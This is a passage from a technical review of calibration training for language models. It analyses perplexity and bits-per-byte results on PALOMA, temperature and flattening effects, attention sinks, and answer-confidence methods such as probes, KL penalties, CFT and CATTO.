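| mC4 | 40.38 | 34.77 | 28.63 | 1.075 | 1.046 | 1.043 |
| Penn Treebank | 171.22 | 164.07 | 111.60 | 1.215 | 1.199 | 1.183 |
| RedPajama | 12.07 | 11.62 | 10.56 | 0.843 | 0.825 | 0.821 |
| RefinedWeb | 47.87 | 42.46 | 40.78 | 1.130 | 1.101 | 1.107 |

Penn Treebank is hard for these models partly because few modern documents share its format. The text is already split into words and punctuation marks, and an "unknown" marker replaces each uncommon word.

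The average perplexities are misleading, probably because one or more models had enormous values. On WikiText-103, average perplexity fell by more than half with hard-target training, from 60.63 to 27.84, but bits per byte fell by only 4%, from 0.920 to 0.881. With tokens of average length, that corresponds to a drop in perplexity from about 16 to about 14, which is probably what happened in a typical model.

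The twelve models had a mean perplexity of 28.1 before calibration training, with GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 12B contributing nearly half of the total. Hard-target training lowered the mean to 24.1, and those two models account for 88% of the fall. Soft-target training lowered the mean only to 25.3, but it produced the lower perplexity in ten of the twelve models. The hard-target mean is lower only because of GPT-OSS-20B. The median change, which no single model can distort in this way, was a fall of about 4% under either variant.

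Magnusson and colleagues found a much more extreme case. One of their models, trained only on filtered web pages, had a perplexity of 391,171 on scientific papers in RedPajama, which contain a lot of typesetting code. The same model could reach a perplexity as low as 14 on academic papers in Dolma, which were processed differently. RedPajama has seven domains, so the score of 391,171 alone would put the model's average there above 55,000, however well it did on the other six.

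Averaging bits per byte is safer than averaging perplexity because bits per byte is a log loss, and a model with a huge perplexity has a log loss only a few times larger than the rest. Soft-target training lowered the average from 1.019 to 0.993 bits per byte, and hard-target training lowered it to 0.995.

Even if overall perplexity is measured soundly, it could hardly change while a model got noticeably worse at predicting rare names or technical terms. In one 7-billion-parameter model, Magnusson and colleagues found that very common tokens, about 5% of the vocabulary, accounted for roughly half of the total loss. Each is fairly easy to predict, but they come up so often that their losses add up.

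### What the intervals cover

Baldelli and colleagues give a 95% interval with every score, and the intervals are very wide:

| Model | Original | Soft-target | Hard-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 6.83 to 13.01 | 7.00 to 12.57 | 6.77 to 12.73 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.5 to 114.6 | 18.4 to 63.6 | 21.9 to 93.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.88 to 19.77 | 11.26 to 20.18 | 11.10 to 20.25 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.2 to 274.3 | 47.8 to 229.8 | 33.2 to 155.9 |

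For all twelve models, the scores of both trained versions lie inside the original's interval. The training may still have had a measurable effect.

The intervals come from a bootstrap, which draws seven sources at random from the seven, with repeats allowed, then draws files from each in the same way and recalculates the perplexity. The middle 95% of the results from 2,000 repetitions form the interval. One draw might include Penn Treebank three times and Dolma not at all, which changes the score a lot. The interval therefore measures how much a model's perplexity depends on the choice of text.

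Separate intervals for the original and trained models don't show how much the change in perplexity depends on the choice of text. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 5 on one source and 20 on another, and an adapter lowers both by exactly 2%. The original model's interval would run from 5 to 20, and the trained model's from 4.9 to 19.6. They overlap almost completely, yet every possible draw shows the same 2% improvement. To measure how much the change varies, the program would have to score both versions on each draw and record the difference. Baldelli and colleagues do not report such a paired interval for perplexity.

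Average bits per byte fell on all seven sources, so it would also fall for any mixture of them. The fall would be between 0.016 and 0.029 bits per byte for soft-target training, and between 0.021 and 0.039 for hard-target training. The average improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to how much text came from each source. The small changes in single models, such as the 0.5% improvement in Qwen3 0.6B, could still be.

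The intervals in the table don't account for the randomness of training. A second run would have different initial adapter values, a different prompt order and different sampled answers. If perplexity varies by 1% or 2% from run to run, the rise in Llama 3.2 1B and several of the small gains could be due to chance. The closest thing to a repeat is the other variant, a separate run with a different loss. The two variants moved perplexity in the same direction in ten of the twelve models, including Llama 3.2 1B, where it rose in both.

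Baldelli and colleagues also trained four of the models with soft targets for about ten times as long, to match the number of updates in hard-target training. The scores in bits per byte were:

| Model | Original | Soft, 189 updates | Soft, 2,016 updates | Hard, 1,988 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.918 | 0.898 | 0.907 | 0.902 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.763 | 0.755 | 0.758 | 0.757 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.367 | 1.217 | 1.317 | 1.311 |
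| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.491 | 1.479 | 1.481 | 1.366 |

After the longer training, all four models still predicted the text better than their original checkpoints, but they lost some of the earlier gain, and Gemma 3 12B lost two thirds of it. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the long soft-target run ended with perplexity close to that of the hard-target run, so the advantage of soft targets there seems to come mostly from the shorter training. It is unknown whether even more updates would push perplexity above the original.

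GPT-OSS-20B does not fit this pattern. Its two soft-target runs scored nearly the same although one was longer, and the hard-target run scored far better than both. The amount of training cannot explain that gap. Either the hard-target loss suits this model, or the single hard-target run was unusual.

### Size, tokenizer and post-training

Differences in tokenizers explain very little of the perplexity gap between these models. Comparing each model's bits per token with its bits per byte gives average token lengths of about 4.26 bytes for Gemma, 4.31 for Qwen, 4.43 for Llama and 4.49 for GPT-OSS. If Qwen3 14B had tokens as long as those of GPT-OSS and predicted the text equally well, its perplexity would be about 10.7 instead of 9.77, still far below GPT-OSS's 104. Bits per byte is slightly inaccurate because it counts the probability of only one way of splitting each text into tokens, but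 Magnusson and colleagues cite work that puts the resulting error typically below 0.5%. A tokenizer is also the same before and after training, so it cannot by itself raise or lower perplexity.

Size may matter for the smallest models. In each family, the smallest model did worse than the larger ones under hard-target training, and the 1-billion-parameter Gemma and Llama models were the only two whose perplexity rose. But size does not explain the differences between families. At 3 to 4 billion parameters, soft-target training lowered perplexity by 12.8% in Gemma and 6.6% in Qwen, but had no effect in Llama. Within Gemma, the 12-billion-parameter model improved far more than the next smaller and next larger models.

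Post-training is a more promising explanation, because the more it worsened a model's text prediction, the more a later adapter can recover. In Sorensen and colleagues' test on chatbot prompts, the developers' post-training had raised log loss most in Gemma, less in Qwen and least in Llama. The gains here follow the same order, with the largest in Gemma, moderate ones in Qwen and none in Llama. The original Llama 3.2 3B also predicted the PALOMA text better than the slightly larger Qwen and Gemma models, at 0.809 bits per byte against 0.869 and 1.086, so it may have had less to recover.

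This remains a guess, since the families also differ in pretraining data and network design, and Baldelli and colleagues did not score the pretrained version of any model. They tested only two Llama models, both small, so it is unclear whether Llama models in general don't improve or whether a larger one would have. GPT-OSS-20B is the only model from its family in the study, so the effects of its size, design and training for long reasoning can't be separated.

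## Whether lower perplexity rules out a flatter distribution

Training that spreads probability more thinly in every context would also make answers to random requests more varied. Baldelli and colleagues measured perplexity to rule out this explanation of their results. They reasoned that general flattening would make held-out text less likely, and found that it did not become less likely. They conclude that the training did not flatten the models' predictions in general, though they word this more cautiously, as evidence against the view that the training "merely flattens token probabilities across the vocabulary".

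The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and the perplexity results mostly support the premise that held-out text did not become less likely. The other premise, that flattening would have raised perplexity, is weaker. It is true of a model whose confidence on ordinary text was about right, but moderate flattening lowers perplexity in an overconfident model, such as one that gives 90% to a token that comes next 70% of the time. The argument therefore depends on how well calibrated the twelve original checkpoints were on ordinary text.

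### When flattening lowers log loss

Temperature gives an exact test for one kind of flattening. Let $L$ be a model's log loss on some text, and let $H$ be the average entropy of its predictions at the same positions. As the temperature $T$ rises from 1, the loss changes at the rate

$$\left.\frac{dL}{dT}\right|_{T=1} = H - L.$$

If the entropy $H$ is below the log loss $L$, the model is more certain on average than its results justify, and slightly flattening its distribution lowers the loss. In the 90% example, $H$ is 0.325 nats and $L$ is 0.765, and raising the temperature to 1.1 lowers the loss to 0.726. In a calibrated model, $H$ and $L$ are equal, so the slope of the loss is zero at $T = 1$. Any other temperature gives a higher loss because the loss is a convex function of $1/T$.

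Even in a calibrated model, mild flattening raises perplexity very little. Suppose a model correctly gives a token a 70% probability, and training lowers this to 65%. The entropy of the prediction rises by 6%, but perplexity rises by only 0.6%. A model whose perplexity barely changes, like Llama 3.2 3B, may therefore still have a somewhat flatter distribution, whether or not it was overconfident before training.

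*Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) shows that a model's entropy and perplexity don't always rise or fall together. GPT-2 was trained repeatedly on text that its previous version had written, and both quantities were measured on human text. When the sampling left out the least likely tokens, entropy fell while perplexity rose from 50.3 to 437. Sampling at high temperatures instead raised both, with a final perplexity of 2,860 at a temperature of 1.5. But at 1.0625 the final perplexity was 306, lower than at 1, probably because a little extra randomness offset some of the narrowing caused by leaving out unlikely tokens.

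Perplexity alone cannot show whether entropy rose or fell. It can rise because a model's distribution has become too narrow or too flat, and it can fall when either problem is reduced.

### Overconfidence on ordinary text

Pretrained models seem to have about the right confidence on human text. When Cao and colleagues had them continue human-written passages, the models' entropy started near the log loss. At the first generated token, the context is still entirely human text, so this match suggests that $H$ and $L$ are close.

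After post-training, flattening a model's distribution can lower its perplexity. The most direct evidence is that *There Is No Free Loop* reduced the perplexity of Qwen3 1.7B, one of the twelve models, by 27.4%, or 0.32 nats per token, by raising its temperature. So flattening doesn't always raise perplexity, at least for this model on that text. Soft-target training lowered the same model's loss on PALOMA by only 0.06 nats per token, so less than a fifth of the gain from flattening would be enough to explain the whole improvement.

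The evidence on other models is less direct:

- The instruction tuning that lowered entropy and raised log loss in Cao and colleagues' tests had larger effects in larger Qwen2.5 models. They measured entropy on the models' own writing, though. A tuned model may be very sure of its own phrasing and less sure when it reads a stranger's.
- *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared Qwen2.5 7B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On a set of competition mathematics problems, at a sampling temperature of 0.6, the trained version's entropy was 0.22, about half that of the original. It took a temperature of 0.9 to bring it up to the original's level of about 0.47. This too is entropy on the models' own answers.
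- *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* reports the same harm from preference training that Nakkiran and colleagues found, but this concerns confidence in answers.

This evidence makes overconfidence on ordinary text plausible for most of the twelve models, but only Qwen3 1.7B has been tested directly. The size trend in Qwen2.5 also fits the perplexity results poorly. If overconfidence grew with size in Qwen3 as well, and the adapters worked by reducing it, perplexity should have improved most in the largest model. Instead, the improvement peaked at 4 billion parameters and was only 2.4% at 14 billion with soft targets. However, Cao and colleagues found that the trend does not hold across model families, so it may not hold in Qwen3 either.

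Mild flattening would explain the differences between families if post-training had left Qwen and Gemma overconfident on ordinary text and Llama about as confident as it should be. Perplexity would then fall in Qwen and Gemma and stay level or rise slightly in Llama, as it did. But an adapter that undid other harm from post-training would produce much the same pattern. For example, post-training may have made a model assign too much probability to chatty phrasing in places where a newspaper would never use it. An adapter that reduced this tendency would move probability from wrong tokens to right ones without necessarily flattening the predictions.

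### The high starting perplexities

Only the original checkpoints of Gemma 3 12B and GPT-OSS-20B had unusually high perplexities on PALOMA, and these two models also had the largest percentage improvements in the study. If some feature of the test raised their perplexities, the adapters may have lowered them only by making the models less sensitive to that feature.

One possible cause is a missing start token. Many models are trained with a special token at the beginning of every text. Baldelli and colleagues specify the length and overlap of their scoring windows, but not whether each window began with this token. If a program converts a whole document to tokens and then cuts it into windows, only the first window will begin with it.

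The start token matters because it affects how a Transformer distributes its attention. A Transformer's attention heads gather information from earlier tokens. A head with nothing useful to gather still has to direct its attention somewhere, often to the first position, which is then called an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the start token received almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. When they removed the token from Gemma 7B, an earlier model than those in the calibration study, attention became more diffuse. Changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", then had a larger effect on the model's internal representation of the rest of the text.

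Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, measured the effect on log loss, using educational web text:

| Model | Log loss with start token (nats) | Without | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.66 | 2.79 | +14% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.22 | 3.32 | +11% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.44 | 2.39 | −5% |

The increases in Llama are moderate because the model largely makes up for the missing start token by turning whatever token comes first into a substitute sink within its first two layers. Mistral has no such substitute, but its loss did not rise. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to a limited stretch of recent text. During training, the start token soon falls outside that window, so the model has to process later tokens without it.

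An effect of this size could not explain the starting value of Gemma 3 12B. Its loss was 0.83 nats per token higher than the 4-billion-parameter model's, more than six times the largest increase in the table. But Peng and colleagues used sequences of at most 64 tokens, and Gemma 3 combines sliding-window layers with full-attention layers, so its response to a missing start token could be quite different. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a much larger effect, found earlier in models that keep only recent tokens in memory to save computation. Their perplexity rose by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out, and keeping four of those tokens fixed the problem. The PALOMA test should not cause this failure, because the model reads each window afresh and can use the window's first token as a sink.

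The lack of chat formatting is another possible cause. Post-training presents text as a conversation, with special tokens to mark whose turn it is, while PALOMA is plain text. High loss at the start of a document would have little effect on the average, since an extra 20 nats on the first token of a 1,000-token page adds only 0.02 nats per token, or 2% in perplexity. The problem would have to persist through the whole document to explain a score like GPT-OSS-20B's. To account for its whole gap to Qwen3 14B, after allowing for the difference in tokenizers, the model would have to give special chat tokens about 90% of its probability at every position, which is hard to believe. More plausibly, post-training made the model worse at predicting plain documents in general.

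An adapter could reduce either problem by accident. It modifies the attention layers, where a missing start token causes its harm, and even a small change there might make the model less dependent on the token. Nobody seems to have tested this. Scoring Gemma 3 12B with and without a start token in every window, before and after calibration training, would take little computation and show how much of the 36% fall in perplexity depends on the missing token.

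The start-token problem does not affect the Qwen results because, as Peng and colleagues note, Qwen models do not use a start token. All five Qwen models improved, so a missing start token cannot explain all the gains in the study. But the only model known to benefit from flattening on held-out text is also a Qwen model.

### Longer training and narrower choices

The calibration study includes an accidental test of whether flatter predictions go with better or worse text prediction. When Baldelli and colleagues retrained four models with soft targets for 2,016 updates, they measured not only perplexity but also first-token support, the number of tokens that cover 90% of the probability at the start of an answer to a random request. Each cell below gives the median support, then the bits per byte on PALOMA:

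| Model | Original | Soft, 189 updates | Hard, 1,988 updates | Soft, 2,016 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 5.5 / 0.918 | 466 / 0.898 | 151 / 0.902 | 166 / 0.907 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2 / 0.763 | 211 / 0.755 | 91 / 0.757 | 54 / 0.758 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3 / 1.367 | 25 / 1.217 | 12 / 1.311 | 10 / 1.317 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 / 1.491 | 166 / 1.479 | 151 / 1.366 | 38.5 / 1.481 |

In the Qwen and Gemma models, versions with broader choices generally predicted text better. The short soft-target run produced the broadest choices and the lowest bits per byte. The longer run narrowed the choices and lost some of the improvement in text prediction. In Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B, the order of the four versions from narrowest to broadest is also their order from worst to best at predicting text. In Qwen3 1.7B, only the two versions with similar support (151 and 166) are swapped.

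If first-token support is any guide to how flat the predictions are on ordinary text, the flattest versions predicted text best, which is the opposite of what Baldelli and colleagues assume in their argument. An overconfident model that benefits from some flattening would behave this way.

The models could also produce accurate random numbers without the extra breadth they had after the short run. On the held-out distributions, Qwen3 14B's KL divergence was 0.31 after 189 updates and 0.32 after 2,016, although its median support had fallen by about three quarters. Gemma 3 12B's divergence improved slightly, from 0.41 to 0.35. So the short run seems to have spread the models' choices more than the training task required, and further training on exact targets removed part of the excess.

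This evidence is limited because first-token support was measured on requests for something random, such as a city or an animal. A model could spread its probability over many answers to those requests and still make sharp predictions when reading a novel. Each version was also trained only once. In Qwen3 14B, the differences in text prediction are small, with the three trained versions within 0.003 bits per byte of each other. Breadth and text prediction might both depend on how far training has moved the weights, without either one affecting the other.

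GPT-OSS-20B does not follow the pattern, because its first-token support does not track the large improvement in text prediction under hard targets. Support was similar after the short soft-target run (166) and the hard-target run (151), but the hard-target version predicted text far better. The longer soft-target run cut support to 38.5 and left bits per byte almost unchanged.

### Changes that temperature cannot reproduce

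There is good evidence that the training did more than flatten the models' predictions. Baldelli and colleagues sampled random numbers from each original checkpoint at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5 and compared the results with those of the trained models at a temperature of 1. If the training had only flattened the predictions, raising the original models' temperature should have worked about as well.

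Raising the temperature did not match the effect of training. For most models, the share of outputs that were valid numbers held steady up to a temperature of 1.5, then fell sharply. At 3, no model gave valid numbers more than 30% of the time. For Qwen3 14B, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 lowered the sampling error only from 0.246 to 0.209, while the two trained versions had errors of 0.097 and 0.116.

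Baldelli and colleagues then gave temperature an unrealistic advantage. For each prompt, they looked at the results and picked the temperature that had the lowest error, ignoring how many answers were invalid. A selection of the errors:

| Model | Best temperature for each prompt | Soft-target | Hard-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.182 | 0.237 | 0.209 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.133 | 0.097 | 0.116 |
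| Gemma 3 1B | 0.280 | 0.242 | 0.287 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.172 | 0.104 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.429 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.190 | 0.149 | 0.112 |

Both trained versions still had lower errors in ten of the twelve models, all except the smallest Qwen and Gemma models. The result for Qwen3 0.6B is based on few samples, because at most 9.5% of its answers were valid at any temperature. Small differences in the table mean little, because the temperature figures are medians over prompts and the others are medians over families of distributions.

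Temperature fails here because it never changes how the tokens rank by probability. If a model ranks "7" above "3" as the first digit when "3" should be more likely, no temperature will correct this. The training did correct such errors, at least on requests for numbers.

The arithmetic results also show that the ranking of tokens by probability changed. Raising the temperature or mixing in some of the uniform distribution would not have changed any answers under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Yet GPT-OSS-20B lost nearly all its accuracy on the grade-school problems. Qwen3 1.7B lost almost a third of its accuracy in the short soft-target run, but was back at its original score after the long one.

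The conclusion that the training did not merely flatten the model's predictions is well supported, and by better evidence than perplexity. It is much less certain that the training did not flatten predictions on ordinary text, because an adapter can act differently in different contexts. One could, for example, reorder the digits correctly when the prompt asks for a random number, disrupt worked solutions to mathematics problems, and act like a temperature of 1.1 on everything else. It would flatten predictions on nearly all text, yet still beat every temperature in the sampling test and change the arithmetic scores. In an overconfident model, it could also lower perplexity on PALOMA.

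In a caption to the longer runs, Baldelli and colleagues write that the PALOMA results rule out only "a global flattening of the next-token distribution". Even this claim is too strong for overconfident models, because the results rule out only flattening severe enough to outweigh whatever the adapters gained on this text.

### Measurements that would settle it

The simplest addition would be to measure average entropy on the held-out text. A program that scores text already computes the full next-token distribution at every position, so it can record the entropy with almost no extra computation, as *Richness Is Not Evenness* did for GPT-2. In Qwen3 1.7B, soft-target training lowered the log loss on PALOMA from 2.74 to 2.68 nats. If the entropy was 2.3 nats before training and 2.5 after, the training flattened the distributions of an overconfident model. If the entropy stayed the same or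 fell, the model assigned the text a higher probability without flattening its distributions on average, and Baldelli and colleagues would be right about this model.

Entropy alone would not show how much of the improvement came from the change in confidence. A researcher could fit the best temperature for the original model and for the trained one on part of the held-out text, then compare their losses on the rest. If the losses were equal, the adapter had improved predictions of ordinary text no more than adjusting the temperature could. If the trained model still had the lower loss, it had improved in some way that temperature cannot reproduce. If the best temperature fell from 1.3 for the original model to 1.1 for the trained one, training had already done much of the flattening the original model needed.

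For Qwen3 1.7B, adjusting the temperature alone might lower perplexity more than the adapter does. The 27.4% reduction measured on other text would take the model's PALOMA perplexity from 15.50 to about 11.3, compared with 14.60 after soft-target training. But 11.3 seems implausibly low, since it is close to the score of the original 8-billion-parameter Qwen, and the reduction may well be smaller on PALOMA.

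The strongest test would apply the same random-number training to pretrained models. Their confidence on ordinary text should already be about right, so substantial flattening would raise their perplexity, and finding no rise would be much stronger evidence against such flattening. The nearest evidence comes from Sorensen and colleagues, whose training barely changed the log loss of pretrained models on held-out chatbot prompts. But that training included free text, which may have preserved the models' text prediction in a way that training only on numbers would not.

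## Training calibrated confidence in answers

Most calibration training aims at answer calibration, where a model's confidence matches how often its answers are correct. The methods differ greatly in how much of the model they change. A formula applied to the model's output leaves its predictions of ordinary text unchanged, even if the formula calibrates the answers badly. Training with a reward, or with a loss on the model's own answers, changes weights that the model also uses to predict text such as novels and web pages.

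### Confidence from an unchanged model

Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, had models sort texts into categories, such as news topics. They took the model's probability for the name of each category $k$, rescaled these probabilities to add up to one, and fitted a correction of the form

$$\ln p'_k = a \ln p_k + b_k + \text{constant}.$$

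Temperature scaling, the special case where every shift $b_k$ is zero, was often ineffective here. Adding the shifts, which can correct a model that favors one category regardless of the text, worked much better and sometimes performed nearly as well as fine-tuning the model with adapters. The correction runs after the model has produced its probabilities, so it cannot change the model's perplexity on any text.

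Fine-tuning with adapters improved the models' decisions but left their probabilities overfitted, and combining the two methods gave the best results. Estienne and colleagues judged the probabilities by log loss, which few others in this area do. But they computed it after rescaling the category probabilities to sum to 100%, so it misses any probability that has moved to other words. A model that gives two categories 80% and 20% gets the same score as one that gives them 8% and 2% and puts the other 90% on words that aren't categories.

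Training a probe also leaves the model unchanged. A probe is a small network that uses the model's internal state to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained probes on frozen Llama 2 and Mistral models. On multiple-choice questions, the probes did better than asking the models for their confidence, but good results on open-ended questions required changing the models' internal features as well, which risks making the models worse at predicting text.

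### Adapters that predict correctness

Kapoor and colleagues therefore added LoRA adapters. In one version, a probe still produced the confidence estimate. In another, they prompted the model to say whether the answer was correct, using one of two tokens. The training data was about 20,000 graded answers from 16 benchmarks, though 1,000 were enough to beat the methods that required no training.

This kind of adapter doesn't have to affect the answers, because a program can generate the answer with the adapter off and switch it on only to compute the confidence. This preserves the original model's text likelihood but requires a second pass through the network.

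This separation can matter a great deal. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models from the Qwen, Llama, Phi and Mistral families to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Each model had an adapter and a linear probe. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 when the untrained models stated their confidence as a number, and 0.73 when the trained probes estimated it. But with the adapters attached, the networks could no longer answer questions, an ability the loss had not rewarded them for keeping. Their perplexity on ordinary text would probably have been very high too.

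Yax and colleagues also looked at what the models had learned. They compared the trained confidence with output consistency,

$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ answer options. Consistency is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it has no preference. On medical topics left out of training, the confidence of Qwen3.5 9B had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and only 0.81 with accuracy. The model was often very confident about questions where it would give the same wrong answer every time. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99.

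So away from familiar questions, the training mostly taught models to report how concentrated their answers already were. That should not require changing the answers, let alone how the models predict the text of a novel. It also limits how useful the reported confidence is, since a model's answers may be as concentrated when they are wrong as when they are right. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) found a similar limit in models that read images. Training a model on its own past accuracy taught it how accurate it was overall, but not which kinds of question were hard for it in particular.

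### What a KL penalty protects

A common safeguard adds a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

$$L = L_{\text{confidence}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\bigr).$$

Kapoor and colleagues used a penalty like this to keep the adapted models' predictions close to those of the original models. The penalty also improved calibration. The average calibration error across six models was 0.299 without the penalty and 0.108 with it.

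*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) measured how far the outputs moved. Its probes flag invented names and other entities as a model writes, and its results show the trade-off between an untouched model and a better probe:

| Training | KL divergence from the original | Win rate against the original | Probe performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model frozen | 0 | 50.0% | 0.854 |
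| Adapter, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 0.894 |
| Adapter, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.051 | 32.5% | 0.894 |
| Adapter, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.005 | 52.8% | 0.890 |

The stronger penalty removed about 96% of the drift and barely worsened detection. Adding ordinary log loss on text was less reliable. Giving it more weight did not consistently reduce the drift, and sometimes increased it through overfitting.

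These divergences give a rough idea of the effect on perplexity. If the original model's probabilities were exactly right for some text, a divergence of 0.105 nats would raise perplexity there by about 11%, and one of 0.005 nats by about 0.5%. (Strictly, this needs the divergence in the other direction, but for small changes the two are nearly equal.)

If the original model was badly calibrated, log loss can change by much more than the KL divergence between the original and adapted models. For example, if a token comes next 70% of the time and the original model gives it a probability of 90%, an adapter that raises this to 95% has a divergence of only 0.017 nats from the original but increases log loss by 0.170 nats. An adapter that lowers it to 85% has a divergence of 0.012 nats and reduces log loss by 0.082 nats. A small KL divergence therefore limits changes in log loss less tightly for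 a post-trained model than for a pretrained one.

The penalty keeps the model close to the original only on the text used to compute it. If that text consists of quiz questions and answers, the model's predictions may still drift on other text, such as novels. This looks easy to fix, because the penalty needs no labels or correct answers. A developer could also compute it on web pages and books, using the original model's predictions as targets.

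### Fine-tuning on correct answers

Many developers want the answer probabilities themselves to be calibrated, which rules out a separate probe. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence in a multiple-choice option as the probability of its letter divided by the total probability of all four letters. They argue that preference training makes models favor one response too strongly over another, and that models then favor one letter too strongly as well, whether or not it is correct.

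Their theory asks when calibration has a price. Let $a^*$ be the highest accuracy that a given type of model can reach with zero calibration error. A model with accuracy $a$ below $a^*$ is in the *calibratable regime*, where it can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Above $a^*$ is the *non-calibratable regime*, where some error must remain. For any accuracy $a$, there is a model whose calibration error, measured for each letter separately, is at most

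$$2\,|a^* - a|.$$

If $a^*$ is 60%, for example, a model with 55% accuracy could have an error of 0.10 or less.

The claim about the second regime is true by definition, since $a^*$ is the highest accuracy possible with no calibration error, and nobody knows how to calculate $a^*$ for a real network. The claim also has little bearing on what a user can do with the output. If a very accurate model is right on 85% of the questions where it reports 95% confidence, a user can remove that error with a formula that changes 95% to 85% and leaves every answer the same.

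The two regimes lead to two training methods. For models in the calibratable regime, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) simply minimizes the log loss of the correct letter $y$ after the question $x$, which is $-\ln p(y \mid x)$. The regularized version (RCFT) also trains on the words of the question and adds a calibration term:

$$-\ln p(y \mid x) - \sum_{t} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \lambda L_{\text{ECE}}.$$

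To compute the last term, a program sorts the questions into bins by the model's confidence and finds the accuracy in each bin. That accuracy becomes the target confidence for the model's top letter, and the other letters share the remainder in their original order. The loss is the squared difference between these targets and the model's confidences.

Xiao and colleagues trained adapters on 3,000 questions for four models that had already been through preference training. On other questions from the same sources, they found:

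| Model | Calibration error: original | Temperature scaling | CFT | RCFT | Accuracy: original | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62% | 64% | 83% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43% | 45% | 60% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62% | 66% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63% | 65% | 83% |

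CFT's advantage over temperature scaling was less consistent on a separate set of science questions. CFT had a much lower error in OLMo and Mistral, but temperature scaling did better in Vicuna (0.022 against 0.033) and about as well in Llama. RCFT's large gains in accuracy shrank to between 2 and 8 percentage points.

The calibration term itself helped little. When Xiao and colleagues raised its weight $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, accuracy fell in all four models, while calibration error barely changed in three of them. In Llama, for example, it went from 0.088 to 0.090. Only Vicuna's calibration improved much, with its error falling from 0.122 to 0.047, but its accuracy also dropped from 83% to 60%. With the calibration term alone, every model had almost no calibration error, but accuracy was near 25%, the same as random guessing.

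CFT trains on a single letter per question, so it can affect how well the model predicts prose only through the shared weights. RCFT includes ordinary log loss on exam questions, which should make the model better at predicting such questions. However, training for five passes over 3,000 of them does not ensure that the model will predict other writing well.

### Calibration terms inside other training

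Some methods try to prevent overconfidence during fine-tuning instead of repairing the model afterward. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, found that this overconfidence comes mainly from training on questions the model can already answer. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on science questions it already knew, accuracy leveled off after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising. On questions that were new to it, accuracy and confidence rose together.

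Their method, CogCalib, adds a calibration term only when the model already predicts the answer well:

$$-\ln p(y) + \mathbf{1}\bigl[-\ln p(y) \le t\bigr]\,\alpha L_{\text{cal}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{cal}}$ is label smoothing, a close variant of it, or a confidence penalty, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The program regularly adjusts the threshold $t$ by checking which questions the model gets right. With label smoothing, Llama 3 8B's calibration errors on five multiple-choice sets fell from 0.095–0.205 to 0.020–0.089, while accuracy stayed level or rose by up to 2 percentage points. Smoothing every example lowered accuracy because it interfered with learning new examples.

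Wang and colleagues also report improvements in Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. But their choice of targets is awkward for text likelihood, because it lowers confidence where the model is both sure and right. If that effect spread to ordinary prose, it would make the most predictable words less likely. Label smoothing increases the loss on such words by close to the maximum amount it can.

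Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, add a calibration term to direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one *relative to* the rejected one. It can succeed while making both less likely, so long as the rejected one falls further. CATTO's extra term is meant to anchor the probabilities. At each token of a preferred response, it is

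$$\tilde z\,(1-c) + (1-\tilde z)\,c, \qquad \tilde z = \sigma(p_{\text{correct}} - p_{\text{rival}}),$$

where $c$ is the model's highest next-token probability, $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability of the token in the response, $p_{\text{rival}}$ is that of the most likely other token, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The number $\tilde z$ stands in for the chance that the top token is correct.

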